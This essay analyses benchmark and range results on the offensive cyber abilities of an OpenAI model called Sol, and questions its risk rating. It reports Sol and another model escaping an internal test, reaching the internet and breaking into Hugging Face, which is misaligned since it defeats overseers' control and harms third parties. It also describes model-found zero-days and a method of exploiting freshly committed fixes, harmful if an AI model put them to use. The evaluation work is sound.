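*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) starts where SEC-bench Pro stops, using 41 flaws in V8 that Google had already fixed. The model gets the flawed source code, a short description, the fix and the usual tools for testing V8, but no example that triggers the flaw. V8's normal defences stay on. The most important is an inner sandbox that isolates the memory that holds a page's JavaScript objects. It is separate from the outer sandbox that Chrome puts around each page.

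The test covers 16 abilities, arranged in five steps from reaching the faulty code to running the attacker's own instructions. Programs check every ability and change the memory layout between checks, so an exploit that relies on a copied address fails. For each flaw, OpenAI runs five attempts, counts the abilities the model showed in at least one of them, and divides that count by 16. The table shows this calculation for one flaw, using invented results.

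| Step | Abilities available | Attempt 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the faulty code | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Trigger the flaw | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Control memory inside V8's sandbox | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Read or change memory outside it | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Take over the program | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 16 | 2 | 5 | 7 | 6 | 2 | 9 |

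In the third attempt, the model learned to locate and forge objects in memory, and in the fourth it learned to read and write memory inside the sandbox. Pooling counts all four abilities, so the model scores 9 out of 16, or 56%. No single attempt scored above 7, and the attempts averaged 4.4, or 28%. OpenAI then averages the pooled scores over all 41 flaws.

Pooling also affects real results. A blog post also titled *ExploitBench* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview averaged 9.90 and 9.55 out of 16 (about 62% and 60%) on the benchmark's own leaderboard in May, depending on whether the harness prompted it along the way. OpenAI's table gives the same model 74.2%, and pooling probably accounts for most of the difference. The pooled figure fairly measures what a model can reach with several tries, but a real exploit needs all its parts to work together in one run.

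Even so, to average 73.5%, Sol must have escaped V8's sandbox on at least 17 of the 41 flaws. A model that never escapes it can earn at most 9 of the 16 abilities on a flaw, or 56%. In Lee and Brumley's tests, which allowed three attempts at each flaw, GPT-5.5 escaped on only two flaws and Mythos Preview on 21. Escaping the sandbox was the main ability that separated Mythos Preview from the models then on public sale.

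The score does not show how often Sol produced a complete exploit. A model could earn 14 of the 16 abilities on every flaw, and score 88%, without ever running its own code. Lee and Brumley counted complete exploits separately. Mythos Preview produced them for 18 flaws, and GPT-5.5 produced one for a single flaw, only when working inside OpenAI's Codex tool. OpenAI's announcement does not give this count for Sol.

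ExploitGym removes this ambiguity by giving no credit for partial progress, so the invented flaw above, which scored 56% on ExploitBench, would score zero. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) contains 898 known flaws, of which OpenAI used 869: 502 in ordinary programs, 181 in V8 and 186 in the Linux kernel. The model receives the source code, a description of the flaw, and an input that already triggers it. It must then run unauthorized code on a separate target machine and use that code to fetch a flag. A second model checks that the exploit used the intended flaw.

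With two hours per flaw, Sol exploited 24.9% of the flaws (roughly 216) and GPT-5.5 exploited 15.1% (roughly 131). Sol's success rate was about two-thirds higher, though OpenAI calls it almost double. With six hours, Sol reached 33.7%. The announcement's results table lists this six-hour figure beside GPT-5.5's two-hour figure, which exaggerates the gap.

The benchmark's creators told Epoch AI that only an estimated 60–70% of the flaws can lead to code execution. If so, Sol's score of 33.7% means it exploited about half of the flaws that could be exploited this way.

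Some features of ExploitGym raise scores and others lower them. By default, it switches off standard defences such as V8's inner sandbox and the random placement of programs in memory, and OpenAI does not say that it turned them on. When Wang and colleagues reran the successful tasks with these defences on, Mythos Preview's exploits fell from 157 to 45 and GPT-5.5's from 120 to 21. ExploitGym also counts only exploits that use the intended flaw, which excludes others that an attacker would use. When all captured flags are counted, GPT-5.5 had 210, 90 of them through some other weakness, which is close to Mythos Preview's 226.

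Sol's lead over GPT-5.5 depends on which of OpenAI's figures for the older model are used. According to Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark*, OpenAI reported in June that GPT-5.5 scored 25.95% on ExploitGym and 63.1% on SEC-bench Pro. In July, it reported 15.1% and 45.8% for the same model. Sol leads by 25 points on SEC-bench Pro using the July figure, but by 8 using the June figure. Its two-hour score on ExploitGym is slightly below GPT-5.5's June score.

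OpenAI may have allowed more time or computing in June, or used another version of the tests. The academic results fit the July figures better. Wang and colleagues measured GPT-5.5 at 13% on ExploitGym, and Lee and colleagues found that it solved 46% of the browser flaws in a slightly larger set. Sol's large lead over GPT-5.5 is therefore probably real under matched conditions. But the June figures suggest that a determined user could get much better results from GPT-5.5 than the July comparison implies. GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version for verified defenders, scored 39.5% on ExploitGym in June, higher than Sol's best result.

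### The comparison with Mythos Preview

OpenAI claimed that Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench while using about a third of the output tokens. The published scores support the claim that it was competitive. Sol scored 73.5% and Mythos Preview 74.2%, a difference of about 5 abilities out of a possible 656 (16 for each of 41 flaws). Anthropic's newer Mythos 5 scored 78%.

Sol's result on ExploitBench matters because the test was one of the few on which Mythos Preview had clearly stood out. In June, Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests and estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend and GPT-5.5 two to three months ahead. The two had looked similar in earlier comparisons, partly because models were already scoring close to the maximum on many of the tests. ExploitBench and ExploitGym were hard enough to show the gap, and Sol nearly matched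 Mythos Preview on ExploitBench.

The ExploitGym results also suggest that Sol is about as good as Mythos Preview at building exploits, but they are less reliable. Mythos Preview exploited 17% of the flaws within two hours in the academic study, compared with Sol's 25% in OpenAI's. The flaws and the software around the models differed between the two studies, so this is weak evidence that Sol was ahead, but it gives no reason to think Sol was far behind. The unnamed sources who called Sol "Mythos-like" were being reasonable if they meant its ability to build exploits from known flaws. However, the models' equal averages on ExploitBench do not show that Sol completes as many exploits as Mythos Preview.

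Users pay for the text a model reads as well as the text it writes, and on a long task the model rereads its own history many times. Using a third of the output tokens therefore does not necessarily cut the cost to a third. When Lee and Brumley found a cheaper way to handle the reread text, the cost per attempt halved with no change in the scores. The choice of harness affected the cost even more, since an average attempt by GPT-5.5 cost $51 in the benchmark's basic harness and $10 in Codex.

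By their figures, an attempt by Mythos Preview cost $204 on average. Three attempts at each of the 41 flaws cost about $25,000 in total and produced exploits for 18 of them, or about $1,400 per exploit. Google pays $10,000 to the first researcher who submits a working exploit for one of these flaws, so an exploit already cost well below what it was worth, at least to Google. A more efficient model would widen the difference.

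Lower costs mainly let an attacker make more attempts. Someone who tests exploits on their own copy of a browser can fail in private as often as their budget allows, and needs to succeed only once. A $1,400 bill was never going to deter a foreign intelligence service. The saving matters more to criminals who make a small profit from each of many targets, and to anyone trying to exploit a newly fixed flaw before people install the update.

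Sol's efficiency may not carry over to such work. On FrontierCyber, a test on current commercial products, Irregular found that each success cost about the same with Sol as with GPT-5.5, or slightly more. OpenAI's figure comes from a single test in which the model is given the fix.

### What a real attack would add

ExploitBench gives the model the fix, which is also available to anyone attacking an N-day in open-source software. But someone looking for a zero-day starts without knowing whether a flaw exists, and may spend weeks on code that turns out to be sound. Even SEC-bench Pro, which gives the model the least information, reveals that a flaw exists, what type it is and which parts of the code to search.

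An ExploitBench exploit that earns all 16 abilities is still not ready for use. It controls one exact version of V8, running by itself. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) compares this to controlling a single tab in Chrome, where the attacker would still have to escape the outer sandbox. Lee and Brumley also leave out the work of making an exploit reliable on versions the attacker cannot inspect, hiding it from security software, and keeping access afterwards. None of the exploit tests includes a defender who notices and stops the attack.

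These tests also leave out safeguards. When Wang and colleagues switched OpenAI's default filters back on for GPT-5.5, the filters stopped 88% of attempts before the model had used any tools, and the rest made no progress towards an exploit. The researchers used ordinary prompts and did not try to get around the filters, so this result is weak evidence of how well the filters would stop a skilled and patient attacker.

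The tests can also understate a model's ability because most stop after a fixed time or number of steps. Mythos Preview was still producing new exploits on ExploitGym after six hours. The skills the tests measure can also be used to find new flaws. While building and running SEC-bench Pro, Lee and colleagues came across two zero-days in V8, one of which allowed a sandbox escape and earned a $20,000 bounty from Google.

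## Searches for unknown flaws in real products

ExploitBench, ExploitGym and SEC-bench Pro all start from known flaws. In two other tests, VulnLMP and FrontierCyber, Sol had to find its own way to attack widely used products with no planted flaws. OpenAI ran VulnLMP itself and relied on it to conclude that Sol was below Critical. Irregular ran FrontierCyber on phones, databases and other products with their normal defences switched on.

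### VulnLMP and the Critical question

In VulnLMP, the model gets the source code of a real product and a harness that can run many investigations at once. It has to choose which parts of the program to attack, write tools suited to that program, and decide which findings to pursue. Sol's campaigns ran for days with a large amount of computing power. The targets were hardened, and OpenAI named two of them in its June announcement: Firefox and Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome.

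A search like this turns up many crashes, and most of them give an attacker no control over the program. OpenAI therefore treated crashes, warnings from memory-checking tools and abnormal exits only as leads. A finding counted as more than a lead only if it had files that reproduced it, comparison runs, and proof of either a security effect or a controlled exploit primitive. A separate verifier controlled the channel for that proof, presumably so that Sol could not get credit by misreading or faking its own results.

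According to OpenAI's launch card, Sol's strongest runs found credible memory flaws in hardened targets and turned some of them into exploit primitives. Sol built a primitive from one flaw that GPT-5.5 had only managed to turn into a crash, and it wasted fewer tokens on dead ends. But it did not produce a full-chain exploit on its own, or any working exploit of critical severity against the products in their standard configurations.

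OpenAI concluded that Sol was limited mainly by its judgement rather than by the breadth of its search. Sol had trouble choosing which leads deserved deep work, turning crashes into exploit primitives, and discarding bugs that could only crash the program. An experienced researcher with forty crashes and time to study only three closely would have a fair idea of which three to pick.

A human expert could supply some of that judgement, and Sol may already have had such help in VulnLMP. In the launch card, OpenAI describes the campaigns as "supervised and redirected over time" but does not explain whether people or software did the redirecting. If experts did, Sol fell short even with their help, which strengthens the case against a Critical rating. But a good researcher might have got further with the same model if it was software that redirected the campaigns.

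OpenAI also did not publish how many products it tested, how many primitives Sol built, or what the campaigns cost, so outsiders cannot judge how close Sol came to a complete exploit. In *GPT-5.6: The System Card*, Mowshowitz guessed from the wording of the description that Sol "got reasonably close".

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) gives the same account of VulnLMP as the launch card, so the published basis for the rating did not change during the 13-day preview. OpenAI extended its conclusion to Terra and Luna because they are smaller and scored lower on tests such as the hacking puzzles.

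### FrontierCyber's results

Irregular's *FrontierCyber* explains how the company turned attacks on real products into a repeatable test. In one task, the model starts inside an ordinary app on a physical phone and has to fetch a file from the Downloads folder, which the app has no permission to read. Irregular sets a fixed goal and starting access, but the model chooses how to attack. The company resets the device before each run and hides a flag where only a successful attack can reach it. Other tasks involve web browsers, routers, image-processing libraries and databases.

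Since nobody knows in advance how to solve a task, Irregular has to predict its difficulty. It considers, among other things, how closely experts have already examined the code, what access the model starts with, and how many steps an attack would probably take. Irregular then sorts the tasks into four difficulty bands. Some tasks use an older version of a product that has a known flaw, so solving a task does not always mean finding a zero-day.

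| Predicted difficulty | Sol | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 5 of 44 (11%) | 3 of 44 (7%) |
| Medium | 10 of 77 (13%) | 5 of 80 (6%) |
| Hard | 4 of 67 (6%) | 3 of 69 (4%) |
| Elite | 0 of 9 | 0 of 12 |
| All | 19 of 197 (9.6%) | 11 of 205 (5.4%) |

Sol's success rate was almost twice GPT-5.5's, but the models solved so few tasks that chance could explain the difference. Together they solved 30 of 402 tasks, or 7.5%. If both had that success rate, the gap between them would still vary from one run of the test to the next, with a standard error of √(0.075 × 0.925 × (1/197 + 1/205)), or about 2.6 percentage points. The actual gap was 4.3 points, about 1.6 standard errors. Two equally good models would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about one time in ten. Researchers usually want less than one in twenty before they rule out chance. The results are consistent with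 anything from no improvement to a gain of about nine points.

This calculation wrongly treats the tasks as independent. The models attempted largely the same tasks, so a list of the tasks each model solved would allow a more precise comparison, but Irregular has not published one. On the other hand, a model might have used a single flaw in a phone to solve several tasks on it, which would make the 19 successes weaker evidence than 19 separate ones.

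The difficulty bands are also rough, since Sol did slightly better on Medium tasks than on Easy ones. When Irregular tested Sol again for a comparison with OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, Sol solved 34 of 226 tasks (15%), with a higher success rate on Hard tasks (17%) than on Easy ones (14%). Irregular warns against comparing runs made at different times, because products change and flaws become public. Still, the 9.6% should not be taken as a fixed measure of Sol's ability.

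Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra, in the later run, solved 86 of the same 226 tasks, or 38%. That is 23 points more than Sol, a gap far too large to be due to chance. FrontierCyber can therefore detect a big jump in ability, and it did not detect one between GPT-5.5 and Sol.

### Three of the flaws

Irregular described three of Sol's successes but withheld the technical details because some products may still contain the flaws. It reported all the vulnerabilities Sol discovered to the parties concerned.

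One was a zero-day in a widely used open-source database server. An attacker with read-only access to some of the data could exploit the flaw to run commands on the machine with the database server's privileges, and in many setups could then read or change everything in the database. Irregular estimated that an experienced specialist would typically need several days to find and exploit it.

Another zero-day affected several current phones from a major manufacturer, including phones with the latest security updates. Once installed, a malicious app could read, change or delete other apps' files without any further action by the owner. Sol found the flaw by listing the phone's apps and working methodically through the components that handle downloads, the clipboard and media.

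In the third case, Irregular gave Sol access to a sandbox and told it to run code outside the sandbox. Sol looked through the software's public source code and noticed a change that the developers had merged 55 minutes before the test began. The change looked like a fix for a security problem, and the installed version did not have it yet. Sol worked out how to exploit the problem and escaped from the sandbox five hours after the fix became public.

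The developers released an updated version four days after that. They already knew about the flaw, so it was not a zero-day, but it was worse than an ordinary N-day because users had no update to install. For most of those four days, even careful users would have been vulnerable. The case is relevant to the government's concern because the method is easy to repeat. An attacker could have a model monitor the public code of many projects and examine every change that looks like a security fix. Developers would have to release updates within hours to keep up.

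All three attacks require the attacker to have some access already, through a database account, an app on the phone, or code running in the sandbox, so none is enough on its own to break into a machine over the internet.

Irregular also ran Sol without the safeguards OpenAI applies for ordinary customers, and it cautioned against treating the results as a measure of what someone could do with the public version.

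### A step up or a slight gain

In the launch card, OpenAI called the GPT-5.6 models "a meaningful step up in cybersecurity capability". Irregular found Sol's offensive abilities "slightly stronger than GPT-5.5". It said GPT-5.5 had also found the most severe vulnerabilities in the evaluation, and took this as a sign that Sol had not reached a new threshold. Irregular did not say whether the three vulnerabilities it described were among them.

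The two assessments are easier to reconcile given how much help each test provides. Sol's largest gains over GPT-5.5 came on ExploitBench and SEC-bench Pro, which both supply a lead to investigate. Its advantage was smaller on FrontierCyber, where it had to find its own lead. That fits OpenAI's finding that judgement was the bottleneck. Irregular saw similar weaknesses. Sol did worse on tasks that required consistent reasoning over a long period or quick decisions, and it did not reliably complete many types of operation.

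The evidence on efficiency conflicts. OpenAI reported that Sol recognised dead ends in VulnLMP faster than GPT-5.5 did, but Irregular found no reduction in the cost per success. One possible reason is that the few tasks Sol solved but GPT-5.5 did not were expensive. OpenAI may also have tuned its harness to suit its model.

Irregular's assessment is better evidence than VulnLMP of how much Sol improved on GPT-5.5, because Irregular published counts for both models and OpenAI published none for VulnLMP. Irregular was not fully independent, since it worked with OpenAI on the evaluation. Its results are strong evidence that a commercial AI model can find and exploit unknown flaws in products that millions of people use. But they offer only weak support for restricting Sol in particular, since anyone could already buy GPT-5.5. VulnLMP gives a better reason to treat the two models differently,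 because Sol built a primitive in a hardened product where GPT-5.5 could not, though OpenAI described only one such case.

Neither test supports the claim by unnamed sources that Sol was as capable as Mythos, although neither included a Mythos model. Mowshowitz put Sol about a third of the way from GPT-5.5 to Mythos, but said this was a guess about something hard to quantify. He expected Mythos would have completed an exploit in VulnLMP at least some of the time.

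### Whether High was the right rating

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) states that a model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions. Irregular's findings can be compared with the wording of both.

| Wording of the Critical level | Irregular's evidence on Sol |
|---|---|
| "functional zero-day exploits" | Sol built them for the database and the phones |
| "without human intervention" | Probably met: Irregular set the goal and the starting access, and Sol found the route |
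| "many hardened real-world critical systems" | Doubtful: the products were real and kept their defences, but Sol solved fewer than one task in ten and no Elite task |
| "of all severity levels" | Not shown: the three published attacks all need a foothold |
| or "end-to-end novel strategies" against hardened targets, given only a general goal | Partly met: Sol devised its own attacks, but had clear limitations against hardened targets |

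On the evidence that OpenAI and Irregular had published by the launch, High was the natural rating, because Sol both found and exploited flaws in widely used products. The findings fell short of Critical mainly because its definition requires exploits of "all severity levels" in "many hardened" systems.

That conclusion is based on Sol's failure in testing, which is weak evidence that it lacks the ability. OpenAI qualified the result in its June announcement, writing that Sol had not produced a full-chain exploit "under the conditions tested". A different prompt, more time or a better harness might have changed the result.

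According to Techzine's *GPT-5.6 Sol discovered a wp2shell exploit in ten hours*, the security firm Searchlight Cyber got Sol to find a way to attack WordPress, the software behind a large share of the world's websites, by adapting a prompt that OpenAI had published for a mathematics problem. The firm gave Sol the WordPress source code and asked for a complete attack that would let someone without a login run their own code on the server. It told Sol to use up to four agents and spend at least six hours. Sol succeeded in just over ten hours, at a cost of about $25.

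This attack requires no prior access to the target, so it is more severe than any of the three that Irregular described. It does not contradict the VulnLMP results, because WordPress lacks the nested sandboxes of a modern browser. But it weakens the argument that the flaws Sol finds are not severe enough for a Critical rating. The main remaining reason to rate Sol below Critical is that WordPress is a less hardened target. Extra training improved the model's results further. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of Sol for verified defenders, found two unknown flaws that can be combined to escape V8's inner sandbox. OpenAI also rated that version High.

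Astra is the first model that OpenAI rated Critical, and its test results show what level of ability the company puts in that category. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which experts watched for safety and checked the results but could not give the model ideas or direct its research. Astra built a working exploit chain against a browser in 29 hours. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the normal protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the chain to the official release. It also took control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account within 12 hours.

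OpenAI seems to have interpreted "many" systems loosely, since one browser and one operating system are hardly many. More importantly, Astra completed its exploits against hardened targets, while Sol did not. Irregular's tests would not have revealed this difference, because Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target by Astra either, and Astra solved none of the Elite tasks. Sol's failures on the hardest parts of FrontierCyber therefore do not show that it was below Critical, since Astra, a Critical model, failed there too.

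The decisive evidence therefore comes from OpenAI's own testing. By September the company had replaced VulnLMP with an expert-led test, and it gives no result for Sol in the new one. Astra could use up to 64 subagents in that test, and OpenAI has not published the equivalent figure for Sol in VulnLMP, so part of the difference between their results may come from the setup. But OpenAI tested both models on Sandbox Bench, a newer internal test with 22 targets similar to its own systems. Nearly all the targets contained zero-days, and Astra broke into ten while Sol broke into one. This is good evidence of a real gap in ability, although OpenAI ran and graded that test too.

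OpenAI had an interest in the outcome of VulnLMP, because a Critical rating would have required it to halt development and would probably have prevented the July launch it hoped for. It also chose the targets, set the budget and decided what counted as success. Two months later, OpenAI did rate Astra Critical, after delaying parts of that model's development and release for several weeks. That makes it harder to believe that the company would never give the rating, but outsiders still cannot check whether Sol should have received it.

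Critics publicly disputed the rating in late July, after OpenAI disclosed that Sol and a more capable unreleased model had escaped from an internal test, used a zero-day to reach the internet, and broken into the AI company Hugging Face. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has…* (Nolan, 2026), Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, said it "looks awfully like" the model involved had met the criteria for Critical. Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, reached the same view on "a plain reading", because the attack had continued unsupervised for a weekend and had combined several zero-days.

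Johnson also pointed out that OpenAI could defend its rating by arguing that the exploits used against Hugging Face were not severe enough. The policy requires exploits "of all severity levels", and it is unclear whether these qualify. OpenAI might insist on something more severe, such as control of an operating system's kernel. But this defence only works against the condition about zero-days. The other condition, about new attack strategies, does not mention severity. It depends on whether the target was hardened and whether the model planned and completed the attack from a general goal.

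The critics' case is stronger under that second condition, but the break-in does not prove that Sol was Critical. Two models took part, and the more capable one may have done the parts that look Critical. Calvin spoke of an "internally deployed model", which could mean either. The break-in does cast doubt on how firmly OpenAI had ruled out that Sol was Critical, since nothing public about VulnLMP had suggested that OpenAI's models might carry out an attack like this.

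Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, argued that if the incident did not count as Critical, OpenAI had to explain how the threshold worked. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the rating but promised a technical report. On 7 August, it repeated that it had assessed Sol as High, without addressing the critics' argument. In the same post, it tightened controls on Astra because it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. Under that standard, OpenAI had to show that its tests were good enough to rule out a Critical rating for Sol, even if the critics could not prove that Sol deserved one. It has not published enough about VulnLMP for anyone else to judge whether the tests were good enough.

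## Simulated attacks on whole networks

A working exploit usually gives an attacker access to only one machine. To reach the rest of the network, the attacker has to explore it, steal logins and move from machine to machine, and much of this work leads nowhere. The attacker also has to follow a plan over many steps and keep track of every find, because a password found in the first hour may be useless until the tenth, when the attacker reaches a server that accepts it.

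Tests on single flaws leave out nearly all of this work, but a *cyber range*, a simulated network for practising or measuring attacks, includes it. UK AISI ran Sol on two such ranges before the launch, and Irregular ran it on eleven shorter scenarios.

### The Last Ones and Doing Life

According to UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, experts build each range with a chain of vulnerabilities, and the attack starts with the intruder already inside the network. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a company network with about 20 machines in four sections. The attack has 32 steps, and the institute estimates that it would take a human expert about 20 hours.

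*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a simulated attack in which the model tries to steal data from a protected internal database. To reach it, the model has to explore the network, steal logins, move between machines and take a program apart to learn how it works. A run can use up to 100 million tokens. No current model can read that much at once, so the harness condenses the earlier work as the run goes on. If the condensed version omits a password, the model may have to find it again.

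Sol completed The Last Ones in 7 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10, according to OpenAI's launch card. The two models were almost equal on Irregular's short tasks. The gap may be wider here because the attack is a chain of 32 steps. A model with a 95% chance of getting past each step would finish 19% of its runs (0.95³²), while one with a 99% chance would finish 72%. A model that is slightly better at single tasks can therefore be far better at a whole range. Real steps differ in difficulty, so the calculation is only an illustration, but its results are close to the actual scores.

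The second range, Doing Life, has 23 steps and better defences. Every machine runs antivirus software, which blocks attack tools it recognises. The builders also switched off legacy protocols, which are outdated ways for machines to communicate that often let an intruder intercept or reuse logins. Sol never completed this range, but it reached step 21 in 3 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 got that far once.

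UK AISI considers the two ranges similar in difficulty overall. If they had been equally hard for Sol, a split of seven successes to none would have come up by chance only about three times in a thousand, so something in Doing Life probably stopped it. The extra defences are a likely cause, but the launch card does not identify the obstacle. In its work on other models, AISI warned that the point where a model stalls does not show why it stalled. The model may lack the hacking skill for the next step, or it may have lost track of a long plan.

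### How much ten attempts can establish

With only ten runs per model, the gap between Sol and GPT-5.5 on The Last Ones is not quite statistically significant. If the two models were equally good and their nine successes fell at random among the 20 runs, Sol would get at least seven of them 3.5% of the time (in 5,860 of 167,960 possible arrangements). The chance of a gap this large in either direction is twice that, or p ≈ 0.07, slightly above the usual threshold of 0.05.

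The scores also leave each model's true success rate very uncertain. Seven successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 35% to 93%, and two in ten with a rate from 3% to 56%. On Doing Life, Sol reached step 21 three times and GPT-5.5 reached it once, but two equally good models would show a gap at least that large more than half the time.

Sol is still more likely than not to be the better model on The Last Ones, because it also led on the harder exploit tests. The size of its lead is less certain. GPT-5.5's 2 of 10 matches the result Digital Watch reported in the spring, so the launch card may compare new runs of Sol with old runs of GPT-5.5. If so, any change in the harness between those runs would have affected the gap.

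The value of Sol's higher success rate to an attacker depends on the consequences of a failed attempt. Someone who could attack the same network three times without consequences would have about a 49% chance of succeeding at least once with GPT-5.5 (assuming a 20% success rate per attempt) and a 97% chance with Sol. With enough such attempts, GPT-5.5 would be nearly as likely to succeed as Sol. Model fees would not be an obstacle, since a full-length run with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 cost UK AISI about $85. On a real network, however, a failed attempt may alert someone, and the ranges have no penalty for setting off alarms. Sol's reliability would therefore matter more against a monitored network than the range results suggest, provided that it could stay unnoticed.

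### Irregular's eleven scenarios

All ten runs on The Last Ones used the same network, and more runs there would not show how Sol performs on others. Irregular's CyScenarioBench is broader, with eleven scenarios that each require the model to carry out an attack in several stages. Sol solved 7 of the 11 (64%) at least once, but Irregular put its average success rate at only 28%.

The two figures differ because a scenario counts as solved after one success, while the average includes every failure. In a hypothetical example with ten attempts at each scenario, Sol might succeed 9, 7, 6, 4, 3, 1 and 1 times on seven scenarios and never on the other four. It would have solved 7 of 11 scenarios, but its average would be 28% (31 successes in 110 attempts). If every scenario had equal weight, the real average implies that Sol succeeded in only about 44% of its attempts at the seven scenarios it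 solved.

The higher figure is more relevant to an attacker who can retry, and the lower one to an attacker with a single chance. Irregular concluded that Sol could explore a network competently, break in and link several steps together, but had weaknesses in operational security, the habits that keep an intruder from being noticed or traced.

Sol's average score on CyScenarioBench was only about three percentage points higher than GPT-5.5's, and it solved one scenario that GPT-5.5 had not. Sol's lead on The Last Ones was much larger. Chance may have widened that lead, or Sol's extra persistence may have helped most on a very long chain of steps with a route that the builders had laid out. CyScenarioBench is the broader test, with eleven scenarios, and its results suggest that Sol improved only modestly at network attacks.

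### UK AISI's conclusion and its conditions

UK AISI judged that Sol could attack "at least small scale enterprise networks with weak security posture". Its examples of weak security were a lack of active defences, minimal monitoring and slow responses to an intrusion. AISI assumed that Sol already had access to the network and that somebody had told it to attack.

The phrase "at least" makes this a minimum. The institute did not find that Sol would fail against anything stronger, although Sol's failures on Doing Life suggest it would. The institute also cautioned that its ranges are much simpler and smaller than real company networks.

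Attackers can meet the requirement for prior access by buying stolen logins or tricking an employee into opening a file, and Sol could take over from there. The requirement for weak defences is more restrictive. An accounting firm where nobody looks at the logs would meet it, but a company with a security team on duty might not. Because Sol was instructed to attack, the test measured what it could do for someone who wanted to misuse it, not whether it would attack a network unprompted.

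The range results and this conclusion were not in the preview card of 26 June. OpenAI first published them in the launch card, on the day the model went on public sale. People therefore argued about the government's request during the preview without a government institute's assessment of Sol's skill at network attacks. That assessment would have helped the administration's case, because UK AISI had described Anthropic's Mythos Preview in almost the same words.

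### From Mythos Preview to Sol

In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 of its 32 steps, according to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access.

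A newer version of Mythos Preview did better in May. It completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, according to the institute's report, quoted in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026). Cooling Tower simulates an attack on an industrial control system, and no model had beaten it before.

| Model | When reported | The Last Ones | Other ranges |
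|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first version | April 2026 | 3 of 10 | did not complete Cooling Tower |
| GPT-5.5 | spring 2026 | 2 of 10 | did not complete Cooling Tower |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 | Cooling Tower, 3 of 10 |
| Sol | July 2026 | 7 of 10 | did not complete Doing Life |

Ten attempts each are too few to distinguish Sol's 7 successes from the newer version's 6, and chance could also explain Sol's lead over the original version's 3 (p ≈ 0.18). The Decoder reported that Sol had the best result on The Last Ones in the comparison UK AISI published in July, ahead of Claude Mythos 5.

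This is better support for the unnamed sources' claim that Sol was "on par" with Mythos than anything the US government has published, because UK AISI is independent of both companies and tested their models on the same range. But it supports the claim only for that range. The launch card gives no result for Sol on Cooling Tower, which the newer Mythos Preview had completed.

The same comparison also weakens the case for treating Sol differently from GPT-5.5. The original Mythos Preview, which had alarmed officials in Washington, completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 completed it in two. By that measure, OpenAI was already selling a model about as capable as Mythos Preview. Sol carries out such attacks more reliably, but GPT-5.5 could already complete them some of the time.

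UK AISI's estimates of the wider trend also indicate that the jump came before Sol. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reports that in November 2025 the institute estimated that cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and in February it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded the faster trend. The institute later called their gains some of the largest it had seen since it began testing.

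### Zero Energy, where Sol failed

The builders of The Last Ones put in a route for the attacker to find, so the range has limits as a test of what a model can do against a well-run company. UK AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, has no such route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that the two newer OpenAI models solved it in every completed run and that Sol never did.

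Zero Energy imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. UK AISI built it with the American security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes three separate systems of Windows accounts, for the corporate, management and research parts of the company. Administrators must use a dedicated workstation for sensitive tasks. The machines run security software and sign or encrypt their internal traffic.

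The model starts on a machine that can reach the network but has no login for any of the three systems. Its goal is to obtain the password hash of the research system's main administrator. This is a scrambled form of the password, and on Windows an intruder can often log in with it directly. The institute told the models only this goal. The successful models had to form theories about how the services worked, design experiments to test those theories, and build or repair their own tools.

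GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 and that an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth. A typical run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, while a typical GPT-6 Astra run took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

The gap between Sol and its successors is real despite the small number of attempts, since Sol failed every time and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded all 12 times. Even if Sol had made only three attempts, the chance that all three failures among the 15 attempts would be Sol's, if the two models were equally good, would be 1 in 455. The gap between GPT-5.5 and Sol is much less well established.

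The network was easier to attack than its design suggests. A mistake in the router's settings let a model fake connections from inside the network and reach protected servers without first breaking into the machines on the outside. The institute had also turned off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects login secrets in memory, because it did not work well in the simulation. No security staff watched for intruders. These weaknesses make the Astra results less impressive and Sol's failure more informative, since Sol presumably had the same advantages.

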